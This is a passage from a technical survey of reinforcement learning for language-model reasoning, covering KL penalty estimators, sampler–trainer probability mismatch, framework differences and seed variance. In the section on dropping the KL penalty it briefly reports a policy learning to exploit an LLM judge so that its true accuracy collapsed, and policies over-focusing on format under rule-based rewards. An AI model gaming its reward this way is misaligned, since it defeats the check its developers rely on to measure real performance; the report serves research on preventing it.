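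Theory predicts this, because subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient. Suppose a model chooses between a common correct answer A (60%), a rare correct answer B (10%) and a wrong answer C (30%), with the probabilities determined by an adjustable score for each answer. Training only on correct answers changes the three scores by +0.18, +0.03 and −0.21 on average, and training only on wrong answers changes them by the same amounts.

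Individual samples behave differently, however. When the model draws A and the program rewards it, A's score rises by 0.4 and B's falls by 0.1, although B is also correct. When the model draws C and the program penalises it, A's score rises by 0.6 and B's by 0.1. With few samples, correct-only training can therefore eliminate a rare correct answer that the model does not draw, while wrong-only training never lowers that answer's score. Zhu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the greater variety they observed after wrong-only training.

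The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because neither finds that wrong-only training beats GRPO at pass@1, and Rahman and colleagues' comparison doesn't test its advantage at pass@256. They do differ on correct-only training, which matched GRPO in Rahman and colleagues' experiments but failed to improve Qwen3-4B in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Rahman and colleagues suggest that clipping could contribute to this difference. They made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, whereas Zhu and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 questions into minibatches of 256.

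Length weighting is a less likely cause. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its comparison of correct-only and wrong-only training with the Dr. GRPO loss and found the same trends.

The GRPO run in Zhu and colleagues' comparison also differed from the wrong-only run in having a KL penalty and normalised advantages. Zhu and colleagues report that their method worked better without the penalty. The penalty probably does not explain GRPO's lower pass@256, since adding one raised that score in Plyusov and colleagues' experiments. Step size is a more plausible explanation. Wrong-only training raised accuracy on the training questions more slowly than GRPO and kept entropy close to the base model's. Smaller steps might have the same effects, but Zhu and colleagues did not include a GRPO run with a lower learning rate.

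The paper's proposed method keeps correct answers in training at a tenth of their usual weight. It scored 76.6% on MATH at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256, and it avoided the decline that occurred when training on wrong answers alone continued for hundreds of steps.

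## KL penalties

In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the GRPO run had a KL penalty and the wrong-only run did not. Such mismatches are easy to overlook because many papers report only the penalty's coefficient, and the same coefficient can produce a strong penalty in one program and none in another.

### What the coefficient controls

The penalty compares the policy with a reference model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes this model as a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. For one prompt $x$, the KL divergence between the two is

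$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gives. Training maximises the expected reward minus a coefficient $\beta$ times this divergence.

With rewards of 1 and 0, the best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference model is right 10% of the time, the best policy is right 23% of the time for $\beta=1$, 76% for $\beta=0.3$ and 99.96% for $\beta=0.1$. Coefficients below 0.1 therefore hardly limit the accuracy that training could eventually reach. But real runs stop well short of that optimum, and the penalty still affects how quickly they improve.

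The strength of a given $\beta$ also depends on how the program scales the reward. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation $s$ enlarges the reward part of the update but not the penalty, so the same $\beta$ restrains Dr. GRPO at least twice as strongly. If a program instead subtracts the penalty from the reward before dividing by $s$, the rewards in a group where every answer is correct differ only by small KL terms. The division turns these differences into full-sized advantages, however small $\beta$ is.

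### Three estimators and two places to put them

No program can sum over all possible answers, so implementations estimate the divergence from sampled tokens. With $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$, the three common estimators, which John Schulman described in a blog post, are

$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u.$$

The average of $k_1$ is the divergence by definition. The extra $u-1$ in $k_3$ averages to zero, so $k_3$ has the same average, and it is usually less noisy than $k_1$. The average of $k_2$ differs from the divergence, but only slightly when the two models are similar.

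A program can use any of these in two ways. It can subtract $\beta k$ from the reward as a plain number, which is the older practice in RLHF, or it can add $\beta k$ to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does with $k_3$. The policy enters the expected value of $k$ twice, through the probability of drawing each answer and through $k$ itself, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y)].$$

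Putting $k$ in the loss produces only the left term of this sum, and putting it in the reward produces only the right term. An unbiased estimator of the divergence can therefore still give the wrong gradient.

Suppose the reference model picks answers A and B equally often, while the policy picks A 80% of the time. The policy has a single weight, the log-odds of A. The true divergence is 0.193 and its gradient is 0.222. A positive gradient means the penalty pushes the probability of A back towards 50%.

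| | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate if the policy draws A | 0.470 | 0.110 | 0.095 |
| Estimate if the policy draws B | −0.916 | 0.420 | 0.584 |
| Average estimate | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
| Average gradient, in the loss | 0 | 0.222 | 0.300 |
| Average gradient, in the reward | 0.222 | −0.050 | −0.078 |

When the KL estimator $k_1$ is used as a penalty in the loss, it has no effect on average. Its gradient is $\nabla\log\pi$, which averages to zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't bias the gradient. The penalty is equivalent to subtracting $\beta$ from every advantage, which adds noise but doesn't keep the policy close to the reference model. When $k_1$ is used in the reward instead, it gives exactly the right gradient.

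With $k_3$ in the loss, the average gradient is that of the reversed divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, which still pulls the policy towards the reference model but with a different force. With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty in this example pushes the policy away from the reference model. The penalty is 0.584 for drawing B and only 0.095 for drawing A, so the policy learns to avoid B, even though it already gives B too rarely.

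Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived the loss column's results for the general case and found such implementations in open-source projects, including TRL and Open Instruct. They also point out a problem specific to sequences. Each token affects the tokens after it, but differentiating the penalty token by token ignores the later divergence that an early token causes. Even $k_2$ in the loss therefore gives only part of the gradient, while $k_1$ in the reward, summed over the whole answer, gives all of it.

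Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, describe the fault in GRPO's penalty differently. GRPO samples tokens from a slightly older policy, so each $k_3$ term should carry the weight $w=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which GRPO omits. The omission matters even on the first update, when $w=1$, because $w$ still has a gradient, equal to $\nabla\log\pi$ at that point. Differentiating $w k_3$ therefore gives $\nabla k_3+k_3\nabla\log\pi$, which in the example is 0.300 − 0.078 = 0.222, the correct value.

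### What the training runs found

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested $k_1$ and $k_3$ in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with RLOO and coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The failures match the table. With $k_3$ in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient. With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama's training was unstable at three of the four. Training was stable with $k_1$ in the reward and with $k_3$ in the loss.

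Of the stable pair, $k_1$ in the reward scored higher on every test. At $\beta=0.05$, its average relative improvement over $k_3$ in the loss was as follows:

| | Mathematics | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that unbiased gradients should be the default, and another of their experiments partly supports this. Putting each estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, and both versions also outperformed $k_3$ in the loss alone. The advantage therefore doesn't depend on something peculiar to $k_1$. It could still come from the penalty's strength, which is also the same in all the runs with the correct gradient.

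At equal $\beta$, $k_3$ in the loss can be a much stronger penalty. In the two-answer example, the two gradients are almost identical when the policy picks A 55% of the time (0.0497 and 0.0500). At 99%, the correct gradient shrinks to 0.045 while the $k_3$ gradient grows to 0.490, almost all of it from the rare draws of B. Shah and colleagues measured the reversed divergence during training and found it lower with $k_3$ in the loss, while the policy's entropy was lower with $k_1$ in the reward. One would expect both results if $k_1$ had simply allowed the policy to move further. They don't think these measurements directly explain the difference in scores, and the reversed divergence is admittedly the quantity that $k_3$ in the loss reduces. But they also found that smaller coefficients gave higher scores with both estimators, so one would expect an effectively weaker penalty to score higher.

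Tang and Munos obtained a different result when they plotted training reward against divergence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH and compared the correct gradient with $k_3$ in the loss, both at $\beta=0.001$. The two curves were similar, probably because the policy stayed close enough to the reference model for both divergences to behave alike. The estimators differed when Tang and Munos trained the 8B model to imitate a 70B one, starting from a large divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced the divergence steadily, while $k_3$ reduced it little. Shah and colleagues did not plot score against divergence. If the estimator mattered in their runs too mainly by changing how far the policy moved from the reference model, those curves would also coincide.

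The corrected penalty in Zhang and colleagues' paper comes inside a larger new algorithm, RPG, so its effect is harder to isolate. They trained Qwen3-4B for 400 steps with a context of 8,000 tokens and reported these final scores, averaged over 32 answers per problem:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| DAPO | 54.4% | 44.7% |
| RPG-REINFORCE, divergence $D(\pi_{\text{old}}\|\pi)$ | 59.1% | 48.3% |
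| RPG-REINFORCE, divergence $D(\pi\|\pi_{\text{old}})$ | 57.1% | 50.7% |

RPG's lead over GRPO is not evidence for the corrected penalty, because RPG also has DAPO's dynamic sampling and overlong penalty, and a wider clipping range than GRPO. (The main text gives GRPO's range as 0.2 on both sides, but the appendix gives it as 0.1.) DAPO is a fairer comparison, but it has no KL penalty and uses a different loss. The direct test would be to add only the missing weight to GRPO, but the ablations vary only the clipping range, the coefficient and the reference updates. The best direction for the divergence also differs between the two AIME years. With a context of 2,000 tokens, one RPG version is 1.7 points above DAPO on AIME 2024 and the other is 0.4 points below.

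### Coefficients that change and references that move

Some programs adjust $\beta$ during training, raising it when the measured divergence exceeds a target and lowering it when the divergence falls short. The target then matters more than the initial coefficient. This helps when comparing algorithms, because two runs with the same target should end up at a similar distance from the reference model, which using the same fixed $\beta$ does not guarantee.

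A program can also replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy every so often. Suppose each stage of training reaches its optimum. The first stage multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and the next stage multiplies the result by the same factor again. After $m$ stages,

$$\pi_m(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(m\,r(y)/\beta\big),$$

which is the optimum for a fixed reference model with coefficient $\beta/m$. Five stages at 0.1 thus amount to a coefficient of 0.02. A paper that resets the reference model and a paper that doesn't may report the same $\beta$ for very different penalties. Zhang and colleagues reset theirs after a set number of steps, or when the average divergence passes a threshold, so their coefficient of 0.0001 restrains only recent movement.

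Resets may do more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*, found that resets lead training to flatter regions of the reward, where small changes to the policy affect the reward less and the reward model is more accurate. Resets also improved RLHF results on TL;DR, a summarisation task.

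### Comparing methods at equal KL

A new method that drops the penalty, or unintentionally weakens it, lets the policy move further from the reference model than the comparison method. If moving further raises the score, the new method scores higher even if its other changes have no effect. This may have helped DAPO in Lian's comparison, where only PPO and GRPO had the penalty. Zhang and colleagues also got better results with a coefficient of 0.0001 than with 0.001, so the gain from even a modest difference in $\beta$ can be mistaken for the effect of a better algorithm.

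One remedy is to plot reward against divergence for all the checkpoints of each run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made such curves a standard tool. They let a large "gold" reward model play the role of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then trained policies against the smaller models. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

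$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. It peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls as the policy exploits the smaller model's errors. A weaker penalty therefore helps a run that would otherwise stop before the peak and harms one that goes past it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO-style training, with win rates as judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score.

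Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty coefficient. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the coefficient, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping the run early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters.

Suppose method A finishes at 60% accuracy with a KL divergence of 40 from the reference model, and method B finishes at 55% with a divergence of 20. If A's checkpoint at a divergence of 20 also scored 55%, A leads because it moved further from the reference model, and B might catch up with a smaller $\beta$ or more steps. If that checkpoint scored 58%, the extra distance alone doesn't explain A's lead. This comparison requires measuring both divergences on the same prompts with the same estimator and software, since different programs can compute slightly different probabilities for the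 same weights.

Equal KL alone doesn't make a comparison fair, however. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. They advise against using KL to compare how much different methods have optimised, because a policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. KL also adds up over tokens, so a method can have a higher KL just because its answers are longer. It seems best to tune $\beta$ separately for each method, compare the best scores, and use the curves to interpret the difference.

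### Whether to drop the penalty in RLVR

Researchers originally added the KL penalty because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. A program that checks a final answer against a known solution is less prone to this problem. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent models whose developers dropped it for rule-based rewards, and DAPO drops it too.

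Experiments support dropping the KL penalty when the rollouts are fresh and the goal is accuracy on the trained task. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on CodeIO, in which a model predicts the inputs or outputs of code, and the run with no penalty did best. The plain recipe in *JustRL* ran for thousands of steps without the penalty, so long training doesn't always need it either.

Stale rollouts are one reason to keep a KL penalty. Shah and colleagues also trained the same Qwen3 model on the Countdown game with asynchronous software, in which an older version of the policy generates the rollouts. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a coefficient of only 0.005 stabilised it, whether the penalty was $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss. They saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH. The result of comparing a penalised method with an unpenalised one could therefore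 depend on how old the rollouts are.

Forgetting is another reason, and a pass@1 score on the trained task can hide it. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and also tested it on instruction following, logic puzzles and science questions:

| Average on the other three tests | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.3 | 70.7 |
| GRPO without penalty | 17.1 | 55.9 |
| GRPO with penalty | 19.4 | 60.0 |

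The KL penalty left maths pass@1 almost unchanged, at 37.2 with it and 37.3 without, and recovered 4.1 of the 14.8 points of pass@256 that GRPO had lost on the other tests. F-GRPO's reweighting recovered more, without a penalty. Anyone who measured only maths pass@1 would have seen no reason to run the reference model that the penalty requires.

The case for dropping the KL penalty is also weaker when a language model checks the answers. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer. The policy learned to exploit the judge, and its true accuracy collapsed. They prefer to penalize the size of the gradient, which worked better than a KL penalty in their experiments. The gradient penalty also kept policies from focusing too much on format when a rule-based program gave the reward, so even a simple answer-checker can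 be exploited.

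## Differences between generation and training software

Most reinforcement-learning setups for language models run the policy in two pieces of software. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts quickly, and a training engine such as FSDP or Megatron computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, yet they give the same token slightly different probabilities, and occasionally very different ones. Yao, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) drew attention to the problem by reporting tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0. This sampler–trainer mismatch can make training collapse. Some algorithms tolerate it better than others, so an algorithm may win a comparison because it is less affected by this software fault.

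### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers store numbers with limited digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A kernel, the small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor, splits long sums in whatever way is fastest. The generation and training engines use different kernels, so their rounding errors differ.

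The number format determines how large these errors are. BF16, the usual choice, is a 16-bit format with 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, so its numbers are eight times closer together, but it is limited to values below about 65,500. Near 20, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If rounding moves a token's logit (the raw score behind its probability) by that much, the token's odds change by 13%, compared with 1.6% for the smaller FP16 gap.

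Even a single engine can give different results for the same prompt, because many kernels split their sums differently depending on how many requests they process together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B answered the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model always chose the most probable token, so the answers should have been identical, but 80 were distinct. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

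Mixture-of-experts models make the mismatch worse. In each layer, a router picks a few subnetworks, called experts, for each token, so a tiny rounding difference can send the token through different weights. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, with Qwen1.5-14B, a dense model (one without experts). In the mixture-of-experts model, the two engines chose different experts in an average of 3.7 of the 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. The log-odds of the sampled token differed between engines by more than 1 for 1.13% of tokens, compared with 0.028% in the dense model. Routing is probably not the only cause, since the mixture-of-experts model had a larger mismatch than the dense model even at positions where all the routes agreed, although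 different routes earlier in the text may have contributed to it.

### How small differences add up

Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the ratio between the policy being trained and the policy that wrote the answer into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{k_t\ \text{(software)}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\rho_t\ \text{(staleness)}}.$$

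Here $\mu$ is the policy as the inference engine computes it, and $\pi$ is the policy as the trainer computes it. PPO and GRPO clip only $\rho_t$. Because the answers come from $\mu$, training is off-policy, meaning that $\pi$ learns from answers it did not generate. This is true even on the first update of a fresh batch, where $\rho_t=1$ makes training appear on-policy.

Suppose the trainer gives answers A and B probabilities of 80% and 20%, the inference engine gives them 90% and 10%, and both answers earn a reward of 1. Equal rewards should leave the policy unchanged. If the policy's only weight is the log-odds of A, the gradient of the log-probability is +0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. Averaged over the engine's samples, this is 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.10, so training makes A more probable. Importance sampling corrects the error by multiplying each gradient by $k$, which is 0.8/0.9 for A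 and 0.2/0.1 for B, and the average returns to zero. Subtracting the group's mean reward would also remove the error here, because the rewards are equal, but not in general.

Small differences between the trainer's and the engine's token probabilities multiply over an answer. If the trainer makes every token just 0.1% less probable than the engine does, an answer of 10,000 tokens becomes 22,000 times less probable. Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel, but the remainder is still large. Thinking Machines Lab measured a KL divergence of about 0.001 between engine and trainer in one training run. If this is a per-token average and the log-ratios of trainer to engine probability are independent and roughly normal, each has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times0.001}=0.045$. Over 4,096 tokens, the limit in that run, the log-ratio of a whole answer then has a mean of −4.1 and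 a standard deviation of 2.9. Half of the answers have a ratio below 0.017, although the average ratio is 1, and about 8% of answers account for 92% of the total weight. An exact correction for whole answers would therefore be unbiased but very noisy.

### Truncating and masking token ratios

Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS), which multiplies each token's gradient by $\min(k_t, C)$ for a fixed cap $C$. The cap introduces some bias but prevents a single token from dominating an update. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model, TIS outperformed ordinary training. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a later abstract on the method, reports better training in standard BF16 and stable training even when the inference engine stores numbers in fewer bits.

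IcePop, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues at Ant Group introduced in September 2025, discards tokens with extreme ratios instead of capping the ratios. It keeps the weight $k_t$ when the ratio lies between two limits and sets it to zero otherwise. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes a test with limits of 0.5 and 5 on Ring-mini-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters. IcePop improved the starting score of 63% on AIME 2025 by over 14% and finished about 6% ahead of TIS in relative terms, a lead of roughly four points, or little more than one AIME problem.

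Fixed limits treat likely and unlikely tokens differently. Let $p$ be the trainer's probability for a token and $\varepsilon$ the difference in log-odds between the trainer and the engine. Yu and colleagues show that

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$, a token with a probability of 10% has a ratio of 2.55, and one with a probability of 99% has a ratio of 1.02. A cap of 2 would affect only the first, although the software error is the same size for both. The bias therefore falls mainly on unlikely tokens, which Clip-Higher was meant to help. The paper's own method, CIS, uses a cap of $1+\lambda(1-p)$, which is looser for unlikely tokens and tighter for likely ones.

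### Sequence-level ratios and replayed routes

GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define it as the geometric mean of the token ratios,

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

and clip entire answers when $s_i$ leaves a very narrow range, from 0.9997 to 1.0004. Their main concern was expert routing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts used for an answer change after a single update, which makes the token ratios jump. On a fine-tuned version of this model, GSPO scored higher than GRPO for the same computation in training and on AIME 2024, LiveCodeBench and CodeForces. GRPO also needed Routing Replay, which makes the updated policy reuse the old policy's experts, to converge normally.

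Both probabilities in $s_i$ come from the trainer, so GSPO does not correct for the difference between the trainer's probabilities and the inference engine's. Zheng, Liu and colleagues suggest that the engine's probabilities could be used in the denominator because the ratio is averaged, but they offer this as an intuition and report no experiment. The clipping range would probably have to be wider. With a KL divergence of 0.001 per token, a typical $s_i$ would be 0.999 before any update, which is already below the lower limit, so most wrong answers would drop out of training.

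The July paper calls GRPO's token-level objective ill-posed. In December 2025, a largely overlapping team, Zheng, Dang and colleagues, took a more favourable view, showing that a token-level objective approximates the true one well when both the software difference and the staleness are small. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using an 8-bit format (FP8) for generation and BF16 for training, and averaged its accuracy over 90 competition problems. With one update per batch, a simple token-level policy gradient with TIS was the most stable method and scored best, but it collapsed quickly without TIS.

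They also made the trainer reuse the experts the inference engine had chosen. This reduced the mismatch, but with one update per batch it neither raised the score nor prevented the collapse of the uncorrected run. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and some form of routing replay. The stable recipes reached similar peak scores. Part of GSPO's lead in July may therefore have come from comparing it with a GRPO run that did not correct for the engine mismatch, although the December experiments did not include GSPO.

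### Removing the mismatch at its source

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order however many requests are processed together. With such kernels, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But the kernels slow generation. Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang engine adopted the approach.

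Thinking Machines Lab then made the trainer match the sampler bit for bit and trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on Big-Math. An uncorrected run collapsed, with a spike in the loss around step 318. The exactly matched run trained smoothly, which is good evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse. A third run with ordinary importance weights was also smooth, so the less demanding remedy was enough in this case.

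Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, changed the number format of the generation and training engines from BF16 to FP16, which made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. The change also prevented collapses in different settings. In BF16, OctoThinker-3B became unstable after about 150 steps, and a Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B run that trained only small added matrices (LoRA) collapsed after about 600.

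### Algorithm rankings before and after the repair

Qi and colleagues also compared algorithms in both formats. They selected 1,460 MATH problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved between 20% and 80% of the time before training, so a sound algorithm should reach nearly 100% on them in training. In BF16 with the verl framework, GRPO peaked at 73% and GRPO with TIS at 82%, and both then collapsed. GSPO stayed stable for longer than GRPO with TIS. A version of GRPO that discards any answer whose overall ratio exceeds 3 never collapsed and reached 95%.

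In FP16, a plain policy gradient with importance weights reached 99%, and the algorithms became almost indistinguishable. GRPO was slightly behind the others on AIME 2024 and slightly ahead on AIME 2025. The BF16 ranking had therefore mostly reflected how well each algorithm tolerated rounding errors. The plain policy gradient scored 39% on AIME 2024 in FP16, compared with 34% for the best BF16 method. FP16 doesn't seem to raise test scores by itself, because the untrained model scored 30.9% with it and 29.9% with BF16 at a budget of 32,000 tokens.

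The convergence in training accuracy is partly a ceiling effect, because algorithms that all approach 100% have little room to differ. The similar AIME scores are better evidence, but they come from one small dense model. Yu and colleagues obtained a less tidy result with three mixture-of-experts models. They trained each on GSM8K with three seeds per method and averaged accuracy over five maths tests:

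| | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

FP16 barely improves on no correction here, whereas Qi and colleagues found clear gains with three algorithms on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Answer length could explain much of the disagreement. Qi and colleagues allowed answers of up to 20,480 tokens, while the GSM8K answers that Yu and colleagues analysed averaged 128, so errors had few tokens over which to accumulate. The uncorrected runs also finished above their starting models, so there was no obvious collapse for FP16 to prevent.

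GSPO ranks last of the ten methods tested on the first model, third on the second and second on the third, so a paper that used only one of these models could have found it among the best methods or the worst. CIS ranks first on all three, but its lead over IcePop on the first model depends on the threshold $\lambda$. At every other positive value tested on that model, CIS averaged between 32.5 and 34.1, below IcePop's 34.2. TIS is even more sensitive to its cap. Lowering the cap from 2 to 1.13 reduced its average on the same model from 31.4 to 8.9, so a comparison that uses a badly chosen cap is weak evidence about TIS as a method.

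### The case for robustness

An algorithm that tolerates software faults is useful because mismatches between generation and training engines are hard to eliminate. Developers use low-precision generation because it is fast, and making the engines agree exactly slows generation and takes engineering work. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that FP16's limited range may cause difficulties in extremely large models. More precise arithmetic makes routing differences less likely but doesn't rule them out. For someone training a large mixture-of-experts model, an algorithm that tolerates the mismatch may be more useful than one that performs slightly better under ideal conditions.

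Experience with large runs supports this. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), which describes training on 60 machines with eight graphics processors each, reports that an unaddressed mismatch could crash a run after several days. Its developers considered masking tokens with very high or very low ratios critical, and they also discarded any rollout containing a token whose ratio fell below 0.00001. *Every Step Evolves* reports that IcePop stabilised the training of Ring-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, after training with the original GRPO had become unstable.

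These results justify the claim that a method makes training more reliable with particular software. They don't show that it learns better from the same rewards, which would require a lead that persists after both methods receive the same correction. Even with a correction, training optimises the policy as the trainer computes it, while users receive answers from the inference engine. Qi and colleagues attribute the lower performance ceiling of the corrected BF16 runs to this gap, but noise in the whole-answer ratios, which slowed learning, could also explain part of the shortfall.

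### Frameworks and library versions

A change of framework can matter as much as a change of algorithm, as with the PPO libraries on Atari. Qi and colleagues ran the same BF16 comparison in verl and in another framework, Oat:

| Peak training accuracy | verl | Oat |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73% | 84% |
| GRPO with TIS | 82% | 88% |

Moving plain GRPO from verl to Oat raised its peak score by 11 points, more than the 9 points gained by adding TIS within verl. Comparing GRPO with TIS in Oat against a plain GRPO score copied from a verl experiment would show a 15-point lead, of which TIS contributed 4 to 9 points. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference between frameworks to their training engines, FSDP in verl and DeepSpeed in Oat, which produced slightly different mismatches between generation and training from the start.

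They also found that verl's version of Dr. GRPO lacked the division by a constant that the published method requires, and corrected it for their experiments. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that vLLM's newer engine did not return the adjusted probabilities it had used for sampling. They patched the engine because importance weights based on the wrong probabilities would be wrong even with perfect arithmetic. Either fault could change a result without any change to the algorithm or the listed hyperparameters.

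Some practitioners now treat software versions as part of the experiment. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) has a chapter on version pinning (fixing the exact release of each library) and advises suspecting the inference engine when training curves can no longer be reproduced. If outputs change after a speed improvement, the book recommends first measuring the KL divergence from BF16 rollouts and checking whether the router has switched experts.

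## Random seeds in training

Two runs that differ only in their training seeds produce different models. A different first batch of rollouts leads to a different first update, and the changed policy then generates different rollouts, so small differences can grow over a run. A gap between two algorithms is evidence about the algorithms only if it is larger than the gaps that seeds alone produce, which researchers have to measure by repeating runs with different seeds.

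### Ten identical runs

The best-known demonstration of seed effects is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), which ran TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. When the runs were averaged in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A two-sample t-test across the whole of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

The p-value of 0.0016 is a little suspicious. There are 252 ways to assign ten runs to two groups of five. Even if every run in one group beat every run in the other, 2 of the 252 assignments would be that extreme, giving a p-value of 0.008. A value of 0.0016 therefore depends on assumptions about how scores are distributed, or on counting successive points of a learning curve as separate evidence. The experiment shows that averages of five runs can differ greatly when the algorithm is the same, but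 not how often this happens.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds determines the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist and of missing one that does. They cover the t-test and a test based on bootstrap confidence intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed runs with replacement. They also show that deviations from the tests' assumptions can make the estimated error rates inaccurate. Very small samples are a problem for the bootstrap because it can only redraw the observed scores. With three runs, the interval for the mean cannot extend below the lowest score or above the highest.

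A benchmark with many tasks gives more scores for the bootstrap to resample. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps of play. They found that conclusions drawn from single summary scores often differed from those of a fuller analysis with intervals. They recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all runs on all games, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and uses more of the data than the median.

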